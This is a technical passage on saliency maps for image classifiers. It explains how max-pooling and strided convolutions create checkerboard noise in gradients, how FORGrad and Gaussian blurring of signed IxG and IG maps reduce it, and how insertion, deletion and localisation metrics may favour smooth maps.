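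Other results suggest that some noise remains whichever path is chosen. In tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, the guided path raised IG's AUC on Inception from 0.655 to 0.712, while SmoothGrad raised it to 0.773 with straight paths. SmoothGrad shifts the whole line with each noisy copy, so it averages over the images along it as well as the final one. Adding the guided path to SmoothGrad raised the AUC by only another 0.003. They suspect that the two methods reduce the same noise, in which case the guided path removes only part of it.

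The IDGI results are consistent with this. On all 11 networks that Yang and colleagues tested, IDGI had a higher insertion score with the straight-line path than with the Guided IG or Blur IG path. Those two paths lose their advantage once the signs and the size of the pixel changes no longer affect how each step's score is divided.

The path determines the images at which the gradient is computed and the weight each pixel gets there. It can avoid images where large gradients cancel, but it can't give neighbouring pixels similar values within any one gradient. This is clearest for the logit of a ReLU network without biases and with a black baseline, where the gradient is the same along the whole straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The path therefore adds no noise, and all the speckle in the IG map is already present in the gradient at the photograph.

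## Max-pooling, striding and the removal of high frequencies

Part of the speckle in a gradient comes from the layers that shrink a network's arrays. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traces it mainly to max-pooling. The paper proposes FORGrad (Fourier reparation of the gradients), which removes the fine detail from a gradient before turning it into a map. The filter improves most gradient methods' results on a widely used test. But that test may give smooth maps higher scores whatever the network computes, so the better results don't show whether the fine detail was noise.

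### How pooling breaks up a smooth gradient

Take a 4×4 array and pool it in windows of 2×2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&2\\0&2&5&1\\1&4&2&0\\2&0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Max-pooling keeps 3, 5, 4 and 3. Suppose the gradient from the layer above is perfectly even, with a value of 4 at each of these four outputs. Max-pooling sends the whole 4 to the largest value in each window and nothing to the other three, while average-pooling sends a quarter to each. The gradients on the 4×4 array are then

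$$\text{max: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0&0\\0&0&4&0\\0&4&0&0\\0&0&0&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{average: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both add up to 16, but max-pooling has turned an even gradient into isolated spikes. If the largest value sat in the same corner of every window, the spikes would form a grid that repeats every two pixels. Gradients in real networks often look like an irregular version of this grid, usually called a checkerboard.

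Strided convolutions can produce a similar pattern. A convolution with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, so some pixels are multiplied by fewer of the filter's weights than others. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the pattern with a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At stride 2 the windows don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every window and −1 at the fourth. At stride 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and get a gradient of 2.

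The more common 3×3 filter does overlap at stride 2, but unevenly, so a pixel is multiplied by four, two or one of the nine weights, depending on its row and column. ResNet34 and ResNet50 also contain 1×1 convolutions with stride 2, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the pixels get any gradient through these. The general reason, according to *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020), is that the backward pass of a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, which enlarges its input and also causes checkerboards when used in the forward pass.

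These patterns appear even when the gradient is calculated correctly, because a tiny change to a pixel that is not the maximum in its pooling window, or that the stride skips, has no effect through that unit.

### Measuring power by frequency

A Fourier transform expresses a map as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (the number of cycles across the image) and an amplitude. The row (4, 0, 4, 0) is an average of 2 plus an alternation of +2 and −2, so half its amplitude is at frequency zero and half is at the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) is constant, so all its amplitude is at frequency zero.

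Muzellec and colleagues averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images and over directions, so that horizontal, vertical and diagonal waves of the same frequency count together. This gave one curve of amplitude against frequency for each method. They fitted a straight line to each curve and used its slope as a summary. A steeply negative slope means the maps contain mostly broad structure, and a slope near zero means they have almost as much power in pixel-level detail.

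On ResNet50V2, the maps from gradient methods had more power at high frequencies than those from RISE, Occlusion and other methods that only compare the model's outputs for altered images. Grad-CAM fell in between. Some of this difference arises because RISE and Occlusion mask regions much larger than a pixel, so their maps can't change sharply from one pixel to the next. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show that the gradient's high frequencies are artefacts.

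### Evidence from each layer

To find where the high frequencies enter, Muzellec and colleagues measured the slope of the gradient at every layer of ResNet50V2, from the logit back to the pixels. The slope stayed about level within each block of layers and jumped towards zero at each max-pooling step between blocks. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar pattern, so the pattern comes from the architecture, not from training. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the slopes became clearly more negative and the checkerboard faded.

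The jumps are weaker evidence than they look because the arrays also change size at those steps, so the fitted line covers a different range of frequencies on each side. Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing slopes across blocks for this reason. Comparing the two networks at the same layer avoids this problem, but they describe the altered ResNet as using average-pooling in place of both max-pooling and strided convolutions, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Some high-frequency power remained in the altered network, and they suspect it came from striding.

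VGG16 is a cleaner test because all its convolutions have stride 1 and only max-pooling shrinks its arrays. High-frequency power rose at each max-pooling layer here too, and in the trained network the convolutions inside each block then smoothed the gradient. Average-pooling instead lowered high-frequency power, leaving less than the convolutions did. Reducing the stride of the max-pooling layers from 2 to 1, so that they no longer shrank the arrays, also reduced the high frequencies, but raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. Keeping only the maximum and skipping positions therefore both seem to contribute to the high frequencies.

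Muzellec and colleagues didn't repeat the layer-by-layer analysis on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, or on a vision transformer (ViT). They found that filtering helped the ViT less, and attribute this to its smoother gradients and lack of max-pooling and striding. The claim about striding isn't quite right, because cutting an image into 16×16 patches and applying the same weights to each is a convolution with stride 16. A transformer's gradient can therefore have a grid pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

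*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proposes that differentiation itself amplifies high frequencies, with or without pooling. The derivative of $\sin(\omega t)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega t)$, so if two ripples have equal amplitude in the output, one with ten times the frequency has ten times the amplitude in the gradient. But "frequency" here describes how quickly the logit varies as the image changes, while Muzellec and colleagues measure how quickly the attribution score varies from pixel to pixel. Wróbel and colleagues also mean variation across images when they call their averaging over noisy inputs a low-pass filter. Using variation across images to explain speckle within one map requires the same extra step as it does for shattered gradients.

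### Do the high frequencies help to predict the output?

If the high frequencies are noise, the gradient should describe the network equally well without them. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with the first-order prediction that defines a gradient,

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x) ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a change to the image. They replaced $\nabla f$ with $\nabla_\sigma f$, a copy without the frequencies above a cut-off $\sigma$, and measured the error

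$$\zeta(x,\sigma) = \big\| f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x) - \varepsilon\cdot\nabla_\sigma f(x)\big\|_2 .$$

The error of the filtered gradient divided by that of the unfiltered gradient is 1 if the filter loses nothing. The controls were a gradient of zeros, one with its pixels shuffled and one of uniform noise.

On ResNet50, the ratio stayed close to 1 even for the strongest filter and was lower than for all three controls. On ConvNeXt and the ViT, the zero and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient, and a control with smooth blobs in random places had at least twice the error of that filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies carry little information and can count as noise.

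This conclusion depends on the spatial pattern of $\varepsilon$, which they don't describe. We can calculate $\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f$ one frequency at a time, by multiplying the components of $\varepsilon$ and $\nabla f$ at each frequency and adding up the results. If $\varepsilon$ is smooth, its high-frequency components are almost zero, so removing the gradient's high-frequency components hardly affects the prediction.

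For a max-pooling window with the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0, 0, 0). A very strong smoothing filter would turn this into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

| Change to the window | True change in the maximum | Predicted by original gradient | Predicted by filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to all four values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add 0.5 to the 0 only | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Add 4 to the 0 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

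As in the two-feature example by Yeh and colleagues, the smoothed gradient predicts the effect of a large change better than the unsmoothed gradient does, and the effect of a small change to one value worse. The two do equally well for a smooth change. The experiment supports filtering if the map is meant to describe broad changes to the image, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the fine detail.

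### How FORGrad filters the gradient

FORGrad computes the gradient, takes its Fourier transform, sets every frequency above the cut-off to zero and transforms the result back. The attribution method then uses this filtered gradient in place of the original. A Gaussian blur instead weakens higher frequencies more, without a sharp cut-off.

For each combination of network and method, Muzellec and colleagues tried cut-offs from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down to almost zero. They kept the one with the highest average score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. The best cut-off varied between ResNets of different depths and between methods on the same network. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) notes that each combination still uses the same cut-off for every image, and that the filter can only suppress high frequencies.

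In their IxG example, the best cut-off was 10, which they give in cycles per image. But a row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, so the number is probably the width of the retained band, counting both negative and positive frequencies. A cut-off of 10 would then leave waves of up to about five cycles across the photograph, or roughly as much detail as a 10×10 grid of numbers. A filtered IxG map looks much sharper than that because IxG multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so nearly all its fine detail comes from the photograph.

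### Insertion, deletion and μFidelity

The score that sets the cut-off combines the insertion test, which Yang and colleagues also used for IDGI, with its reverse, deletion. Let $T_i$ be the $i$ highest-scoring of $d$ pixels and $p$ the network's probability for the class. Insertion restores the photograph's pixels to a baseline image, such as a black or blurred one, and deletion replaces them with the baseline's in the same order:

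$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p\big(x \text{ with only } T_i \text{ kept}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p\big(x \text{ with } T_i \text{ replaced}\big) .$$

A good ranking should make the probability rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. Muzellec and colleagues define faithfulness as the difference Ins − Del, which is the same kind of measure as DiffID. It depends only on the order of the pixels, so doubling every score in a map does not change its faithfulness.

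μFidelity also takes account of the size of the scores. It replaces many random sets of pixels $S$ with the baseline and computes the correlation between the total score of each set and the drop in the output:

$$\mu\mathrm{F} = \operatorname{Corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})\Big) .$$

A map gets a high μFidelity if removing a set with a larger total score lowers the output more.

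### Gains from filtering

Muzellec and colleagues tested the filter on another 1,280 ImageNet photographs. They also applied it to the finished map instead of the gradient. These are the faithfulness scores on ResNet50:

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered map | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| IxG | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
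| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Most methods improved a lot, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which already scored well, gained nothing. RISE still scored highest, at 0.41, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, while a filtered raw gradient took less than one second.

For IxG and IG, filtering the gradient works better than filtering the map because the gradient is multiplied by the pixel values after it is filtered. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values (1, 0) and gradients (4, 0). Averaging the gradients gives (2, 2), and multiplying by the pixel values gives a map of (2, 0), which still separates the bright pixel from the dark one. Averaging the unfiltered map, (4, 0), gives (2, 2), which loses that distinction.

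The benefit was smaller and less consistent on the other networks. On ConvNeXt, the raw gradient rose from −0.01 to 0.06 and SmoothGrad from 0.02 to 0.05, but IG fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Muzellec and colleagues could have left the gradient unfiltered when they chose the cut-off, so for IG their choice apparently didn't carry over to new images. On the ViT, the filter raised SmoothGrad from 0.11 to 0.17 and IG from 0.19 to 0.21, and left IxG at 0.16.

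μFidelity hardly moved on ResNet50, with no method changing by more than 0.02. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours high frequencies and can't register the improvement. To check, they made random maps that were the same for any network. Some had a single smooth blob in a random place, and others had the blob's pixels scattered over the whole image. The blobs had a μFidelity of 0.14 and the scattered versions 0.31, against 0.39 for the raw gradient.

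Their argument holds up, but the result also casts doubt on μFidelity as a measure. A random map contains no information about the network, so its correlation should be near zero, yet it is positive. One possible reason is that the random sets differ in size. Removing a larger set of pixels lowers the output further, and the attribution scores of those pixels also have a larger sum, so the two would correlate whichever pixels the map highlights.

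Muzellec and colleagues also rank the methods by the sum of faithfulness and μFidelity minus sensitivity (how much a map changes under a little noise). They report that gradient methods dominate the top five after filtering. On ResNet50, however, the same four gradient methods were already in the top five before filtering, along with a version of Grad-CAM.

### Tuning and judging with the same score

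Muzellec and colleagues tuned only the cut-off for each method and network, and they tested it on different photographs from the ones they used to choose it. Overfitting to particular images is therefore a minor concern. A larger concern is that they used the same measure to choose how much detail to remove and to judge whether removing it helped. The cut-off with the highest faithfulness often didn't have the highest μFidelity, so choosing it by a different measure would have produced different maps.

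Sensitivity, which was not used in the tuning, improved for several methods. Lower sensitivity means a more stable map, though not necessarily a more accurate one. For the raw gradient on ResNet50, sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.53, but for IG it rose from 0.72 to 0.76.

Muzellec and colleagues also changed the baseline used for insertion and deletion from zero to uniform noise. The raw gradient still improved, from 0.17 to 0.28 after rounding, but the gain for IG shrank to almost nothing, with scores of 0.06 before filtering and 0.07 after. (For filtered IxG they print 0.35, but its insertion and deletion scores differ by only 0.22, still an improvement on 0.15.)

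Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tested FORGrad independently in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* and found smaller gains, from 0.374 to 0.407 for IG and from 0.294 to 0.308 for the raw gradient. They label these results as ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores equal their averages over ResNet50, VGG16, ConvNeXt and a ViT. If the filtered scores are also averages, the gains may be smaller partly because some of these networks benefit less from filtering.

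Møller and colleagues also took tuning much further with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) follows a similar approach. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM reached a faithfulness score of 0.607, compared with 0.568 for RISE and 0.397 for IG. With Ra-NEM, removing 17% of the image was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 31% for IG. This test is also based on removing pixels, so the agreement is unsurprising. Such results show that the training works, but not that insertion and deletion measure the right thing.

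### Scores for connected regions

Muzellec and colleagues used the same random blobs and scattered pixels to test whether the faithfulness measure favours smooth maps. The blobs scored −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, and they concluded that the measure has no apparent bias. But a randomly placed blob usually misses the parts of the object that matter, so this test can't rule out an advantage for a smooth patch that lands on the object, where a filtered gradient is likely to put it.

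Deleting the randomly scattered pixels gave a deletion score of 0.138, almost as good as the raw gradient's 0.127, while the blobs scored 0.205. Replacing scattered pixels damages the whole photograph, even if the map used to choose them contains no information about the network. Deletion may therefore favour scattered maps.

Smooth maps appear to score better on the insertion metric. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) blurred attribution maps for a VGG19 network by different amounts. Their maps show where a photograph changes most when an algorithm searches for a small alteration that changes the network's label for it.

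| Standard deviation of the blur | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Blurring adds no information about the network, yet it raises the difference between the scores from 0.47 to about 0.51. FORGrad's results have the same pattern. With the noise baseline, filtering raised the raw gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Across methods and networks, Muzellec and colleagues found strong evidence that filtering changed insertion scores (Bayes factor 11.3) and little evidence that it changed deletion scores (1.8).

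Elliott and colleagues also scored a map made without any network, by taking the difference between a photograph and a blurred copy of it. Its insertion score was 0.59 and its deletion score 0.14, both better than the raw gradient's 0.51 and 0.19. A method can therefore beat the raw gradient on both tests just by marking the detailed parts of a photograph. This matters for filtered IxG, whose fine detail comes from the photograph.

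*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), which shares a co-author, Thomas Fel, with *Saliency Strikes Back*, offers an explanation for insertion's behaviour. The study compared attribution methods on ResNet50 using 11 baselines and found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still unlike anything in the training data. The best-scoring methods make the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps. Restoring a connected piece of the photograph probably does this faster than restoring the same number of scattered pixels.

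Most of the deletion score comes from more natural images, but deletion's ranking of methods changes with the baseline. Picard and colleagues prove that this can happen even for a linear classifier. If deletion sets pixels to zero, the best possible maps include IxG and IG, because removing pixel $i$ lowers the logit by its weight times its value. If deletion adds uniform noise to the same classifier's input instead, the effect no longer depends on the pixel's value, and the raw gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

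Herdt and colleagues removed the checkerboard by replacing most of a network's strided convolutions with ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step, and training the new layers to imitate the old ones. ResNet50's accuracy barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.05%. Across three ImageNet networks, maps computed at hidden layers with DeepLift, a method related to IG, had insertion scores that were 2.1% higher on average, but deletion scores that were 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may really rely more on some pixels than on others because of its strides. In that case, part of the checkerboard correctly describes the network rather than being an artefact, and a smoother map hides it.

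A general preference for smooth maps can't explain all the results, however. In the tests by Møller and colleagues, RISE, whose maps are smooth, beat IG on ResNet50 and VGG16, but the order reversed on the other two networks:

| Network | RISE | IG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 0.456 |

They suggest that a bias towards connected regions helps with some convolutional networks but hurts with networks that process an image in patches. Smooth maps may describe ResNet50 and VGG16 better, or those two networks may just recover faster when insertion restores a connected region. Insertion and deletion scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

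## Blurring the finished map with a Gaussian kernel

FORGrad filters the gradient before an attribution method uses it. Rao and colleagues tried the simpler step of blurring the finished map with a Gaussian kernel. On VGG networks, this made IG at the pixels localise better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The blur lets positive and negative scores cancel, so it has to come before any step that removes the signs.

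### S-IxG and S-IntGrad step by step

S-IxG and S-IntGrad are the blurred versions of IxG and IG. To compute one and test it on a grid:

1. Compute the IxG or IG scores for the logit and keep their signs.
2. Add up the scores of the colour channels, which gives each pixel $p$ one signed number $A(p)$.
3. Replace each $A(p)$ with a weighted average over a window of $K \times K$ pixels around $p$. The weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of $K/4$.
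4. Set the negative values to zero and compute the localisation score from the rest.

As a formula, the third step is

$$\tilde A(p) = \sum_{q} w(q)\,A(p+q), \qquad w(q) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\|q\|^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{K}{4},$$

where $q$ runs over the positions in the window relative to its centre, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1.

Rao and colleagues don't list the fourth step separately, but it follows from the localisation formula, which counts only positive scores, and from their pictures of blurred maps, which still contain negative regions. The second and third steps can be swapped because both only add up scores, but the third and fourth can't.

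For $K = 129$, the standard deviation is 32.25 pixels, and the window ends 64 pixels from its centre, or just under two standard deviations. A pixel at the middle of the window's edge has 14% of the centre pixel's weight, so the window cuts the Gaussian off fairly abruptly.

### What the scores in a window add up to

Near a given image, a ReLU network's logit is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a contribution from the biases. The IxG scores are the terms of that weighted sum. Rao and colleagues suggest that the blur works because the scores in a large enough window add up to the network's local output, apart from the biases.

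The chain rule makes this more precise. Let $a_{k,p}$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $p$ of the final convolutional layer, and let $g_{k,p}$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to it. The final-layer IxG score at $p$ is $r_p = \sum_k a_{k,p}\,g_{k,p}$. The IxG map at the input is then a sum of smaller maps, one for each final-layer position:

$$\mathrm{IxG}_i = \sum_p A_i^{(p)}, \qquad A_i^{(p)} = \sum_k g_{k,p} \sum_c x_{i,c}\,\frac{\partial a_{k,p}}{\partial x_{i,c}} .$$

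In a network without biases, completeness holds for every activation $a_{k,p}$ as well as for the logit, so each small map adds up to the final-layer score:

$$\sum_i A_i^{(p)} = r_p .$$

The input map therefore still contains each final-layer score $r_p$, but split into positive and negative pieces scattered over the receptive field of $p$. Summing over a window that covers the whole receptive field recovers $r_p$. A smaller window includes only some of the pieces, and their sum may be much larger than $r_p$ or have the opposite sign.

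Take a row of eight pixels and two final-layer positions with scores of +1 and −1. Suppose the first position depends only on the left four pixels and the second only on the right four, and the input scores are

$$(5,\,-3,\,-4,\,3 \;\mid\; 4,\,-6,\,5,\,-4) .$$

Only the left half supports the class, but it has 8 units of positive score and the right half has 9, so the left half's share of the positive score is 0.47. Summing the scores in pairs gives (2, −1 | −2, 1) and raises the share to 0.67. Summing them in fours gives (1 | −1) and raises it to 1.

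For IG, the pieces that belong to position $p$ sum to the change in the logit that passes through $p$ along the path from the baseline to the image. This holds with or without biases, because a constant has no effect on a change. S-IntGrad therefore has a firmer basis than S-IxG in networks with biases, such as the VGG networks in these experiments.

An S-IxG score also has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on receptive fields. Imagine a faint shadow with soft edges over the image, centred on pixel $p$, which multiplies each pixel value by $1 - t\,w(q)$, where $q$ is the pixel's position relative to $p$. For a very small $t$, the logit falls by

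$$t \sum_q w(q)\,\mathrm{IxG}(p+q) = t\,\tilde A(p) .$$

The shadow fades the image towards the colour the network encodes as zero, which is often the average colour rather than black. The S-IxG score is the rate at which the logit falls as this shadow deepens, and an unblurred IxG score is the same rate for a shadow one pixel wide. The blurred map is therefore still a derivative of the original logit at the original image, but it measures the response to a broader change.

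### A small difference under a lot of noise

Random scores give a better idea of how large the window has to be. Suppose every pixel of a 448×448 grid has an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.02 in the correct cell and −0.01 in the other three. No one could see this difference in the map, because the standard deviation is at least 50 times the size of either mean.

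The localisation score depends on the average positive part in each cell. For a normal variable $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is

$$\mathbb E[\max(X,0)] = s\,\varphi(\mu/s) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. With $s = 1$, the average is 0.409 in the right cell and 0.394 in each of the others. The localisation score is $0.409/(0.409 + 3 \times 0.394)$, or 0.26, hardly better than an even map.

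The blur leaves the means unchanged but averages the noise over thousands of pixels. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ divides independent noise by $2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma$, which is about 114 for $K = 129$. The standard deviation of the noise drops to 0.0087, less than half the mean in the right cell. The average positive part is 0.0200 in the right cell and 0.0006 in each of the others, and the localisation score is 0.92. The actual window stops at two standard deviations, so it averages over slightly fewer pixels, which lowers the reduction to about 105-fold and the score to 0.90. Both scores ignore the strips along the borders between cells, where a window covers parts of two or more photographs.

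The unblurred map already contained the information needed to identify the right cell. Each cell has 50,176 pixels, so the signed scores in the right cell add up to about +1,004 and those in each of the other cells to about −502, give or take 224. The localisation formula loses this difference when it discards the negative scores.

Real scores aren't independent from pixel to pixel. If the noise had the same value throughout each block of 8×8 pixels, a window with $K = 129$ would average over 64 times fewer independent values. It would reduce the noise only about 13-fold, and the localisation score would be 0.35. But nearby positive and negative pieces of the same final-layer score cancel faster than independent noise would. The example explains how a blur can uncover a small difference, but it can't predict the right $K$ for a real network.

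### Removing the signs too early

Setting negative scores to zero before the blur would prevent the whole effect. In the noise example, the map would then average 0.409 in the right cell and 0.394 elsewhere. A blur doesn't change averages, so the localisation score would stay at 0.26 however large the kernel is.

Using absolute values gives an even worse localisation score, 0.250 before and after any blur, because the average absolute score is 0.7980 in the right cell and 0.7979 in the others. This difference comes from the size of the means, not their signs, so a mean of −0.02 in the right cell would have produced the same map.

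Blurring a row of scores that alternates between +1 and −1 removes it almost completely. Taking absolute values first turns the row into a constant 1, which blurring doesn't change. This is why the remedy applies to IxG and IG but not to the usual raw gradient map, which shows absolute values. Blurring a raw gradient that still has its signs would measure the effect of slightly brightening a whole region. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but it differs from how much the region contributes.

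### Kernel size as a frequency cut-off

A blur multiplies each wave in the map by a factor that depends on its frequency. For a Gaussian, with $u$ in cycles per pixel, the factor is

$$H(u) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2u^2} .$$

The Gaussian kernel's frequency response equals 1 at frequency zero, so blurring preserves the average score. The response falls smoothly as the frequency rises, reaching one half at $u \approx 0.187/\sigma$, or about $0.75/K$. A kernel of size $K$ therefore halves the amplitude of waves about $1.33K$ pixels long and weakens shorter ones more. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the waves it halves have about $168/K$ cycles across the width.

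The noise columns below use the independent noise of the four-cell example and take the edge of the window into account.

| $K$ | Standard deviation (pixels) | Half strength (cycles per photograph) | Noise reduction | Localisation score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.25 | 18.7 | 7-fold | 0.30 |
| 17 | 4.25 | 9.9 | 14-fold | 0.36 |
| 33 | 8.25 | 5.1 | 27-fold | 0.46 |
| 65 | 16.25 | 2.6 | 53-fold | 0.67 |
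| 129 | 32.25 | 1.3 | 105-fold | 0.90 |

The frequencies are for a full Gaussian, and cutting it off at the window's edge raises them by about a tenth. The table leaves out $K = 257$ because that window is wider than a 224-pixel cell, so a border affects every position in the grid.

FORGrad's best cut-off for IxG on ResNet50 probably kept waves of up to about five cycles per photograph, the frequency at which a blur with $K = 33$ reaches half strength. A blur with $K = 129$ removes far more. Because S-IxG blurs the product of gradient and pixel value, it also removes the photograph's own detail, which FORGrad keeps.

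### Localisation on VGG networks

On VGG11, both S-IxG and S-IntGrad localise much better than the unblurred maps at the input and at the middle layer, and the improvement grows with $K$. S-IntGrad at the input with $K = 257$ localises better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Rao and colleagues later found the same on VGG19, which has twice as many convolutional layers. On ResNets, S-IntGrad also localises better than the unblurred map, but S-IxG does not.

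The comparison with Grad-CAM is impressive because the IG map covers the entire network. But the localisation score in the grid test only requires a map to show roughly which quarter of the grid supports the class, and a map with $K = 257$ can show little else. The result shows that the signed pixel scores contain this information, but not that the blurred map is the more useful one for a single photograph.

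Rao and colleagues illustrated S-IxG with $K = 129$ at the input, 17 at the middle layer and 9 at the final layer. Because the arrays shrink with depth, one position in both VGG networks corresponds to 8 image pixels at the middle layer and 16 at the final layer. If the blur is applied before the map is enlarged to 448×448, as these sizes suggest, the windows are 129, 136 and 144 pixels wide, or about 30% of the width of the grid at every depth. With these kernels, S-IxG localises well at all three layers, whereas unblurred IxG does so only at the final one.

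Rao and colleagues also averaged the signed maps over the whole set of grids. Without a blur, positive and negative scores are mixed together. As the kernel grows, the positive score gathers in the cell of the class being explained and the negative score outside it. In one grid with a dog and a wolf, the unblurred IxG map has strong scores around both animals. With $K = 129$, only the dog keeps a positive score, so negative scores near the wolf must have outweighed the positive ones. On a single photograph without a grid, the positive score concentrates inside the box around the object.

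The separation of signs is better evidence for the cancellation mechanism than the localisation scores are. If the blur only spread the positive score over a wider area, we would not expect negative regions over the other photographs. Negative regions are also plausible for a classifier, because evidence for one class often counts against another.

### Agreement with Grad-CAM on individual grids

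Rao and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the localisation scores of each blurred map at the input and those of Grad-CAM at the final layer, as they had for the unblurred maps.

| Map and network | No blur | $K=9$ | $K=17$ | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-IntGrad, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| S-IntGrad, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
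| S-IxG, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| S-IxG, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The smallest kernel, $K = 9$, makes little difference, especially for IxG, even though it removes more than 99.9% of a checkerboard in which positive and negative scores alternate from one pixel to the next in both directions. Removing the finest pattern from pooling therefore does little to reveal which grids have clearly located evidence, although that pattern may be the most visible part of the noise. The larger gains come between $K = 17$ and $K = 65$, so the scores that need to cancel must often be tens of pixels apart.

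Deeper pooling layers may account for some of this. After the fifth and last max-pooling layer of a VGG network, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart in the image, so the spikes that pooling creates can also be 32 pixels apart. A kernel with $K = 33$ leaves about a quarter of a 32-pixel wave, and one with $K = 65$ leaves about 1%. These experiments did not separate the effect of pooling from that of mixed signs in the convolutions, so pooling is only a plausible contributor.

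For S-IntGrad, the correlation with Grad-CAM peaks at $K = 129$ on both networks and then falls, although the localisation scores, which measure how much positive score lands in the right cell, keep improving up to $K = 257$. For S-IxG, the correlation peaks earlier, at $K = 65$.

Rao and colleagues think the success of the blur could indicate that the networks have a small effective receptive field, the part of the receptive field that carries most of the influence. We can't tell from the peaks whether this is right. Based on layer sizes alone, one position in the last convolutional layer depends on 134×134 pixels in VGG11 and 252×252 in VGG19. If those full areas determined the best kernel, VGG19 should need one almost twice as large, but it peaks at the same $K$. The effective areas might well be smaller and more alike. The true peaks could also differ by quite a lot without the table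 showing it, since each tested kernel is roughly twice the size of the one before.

S-IxG never reaches a correlation of 0.5, even on these two networks. One possible reason is that window sums of IxG, unlike those of IG, leave out the contribution of the biases. Another is that IG averages gradients over a path and may start with less noise. Even without any blur, IG has a higher correlation than IxG.

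A correlation of 0.80 still doesn't mean that the maps match, because it compares only one number per map. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared the maps by eye, with $K = 129$ and one grid from each part of Grad-CAM's ranking. On the VGG networks, all three methods highlighted similar regions, even in the grids where Grad-CAM localised badly. The blurred maps were somewhat coarser, which is consistent with the frequencies they retain. Grad-CAM's 28×28 map can hold up to 14 cycles across the grid, while a blur with $K = 129$ removes more than half the amplitude of any wave with more than about 2.6 cycles.

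Grad-CAM is not a standard of correctness either, since it gives score to disconnected cells in DiFull, which IG never does before blurring. The agreement between the two methods is informative mainly because they compute their scores differently. Grad-CAM multiplies averaged gradients by activations near the top of the network, while IG adds up signed scores from the pixels. When both methods locate the evidence in a grid poorly, the cause is more likely to be the network's response to that grid than a defect in either method.

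### Compared with SmoothGrad

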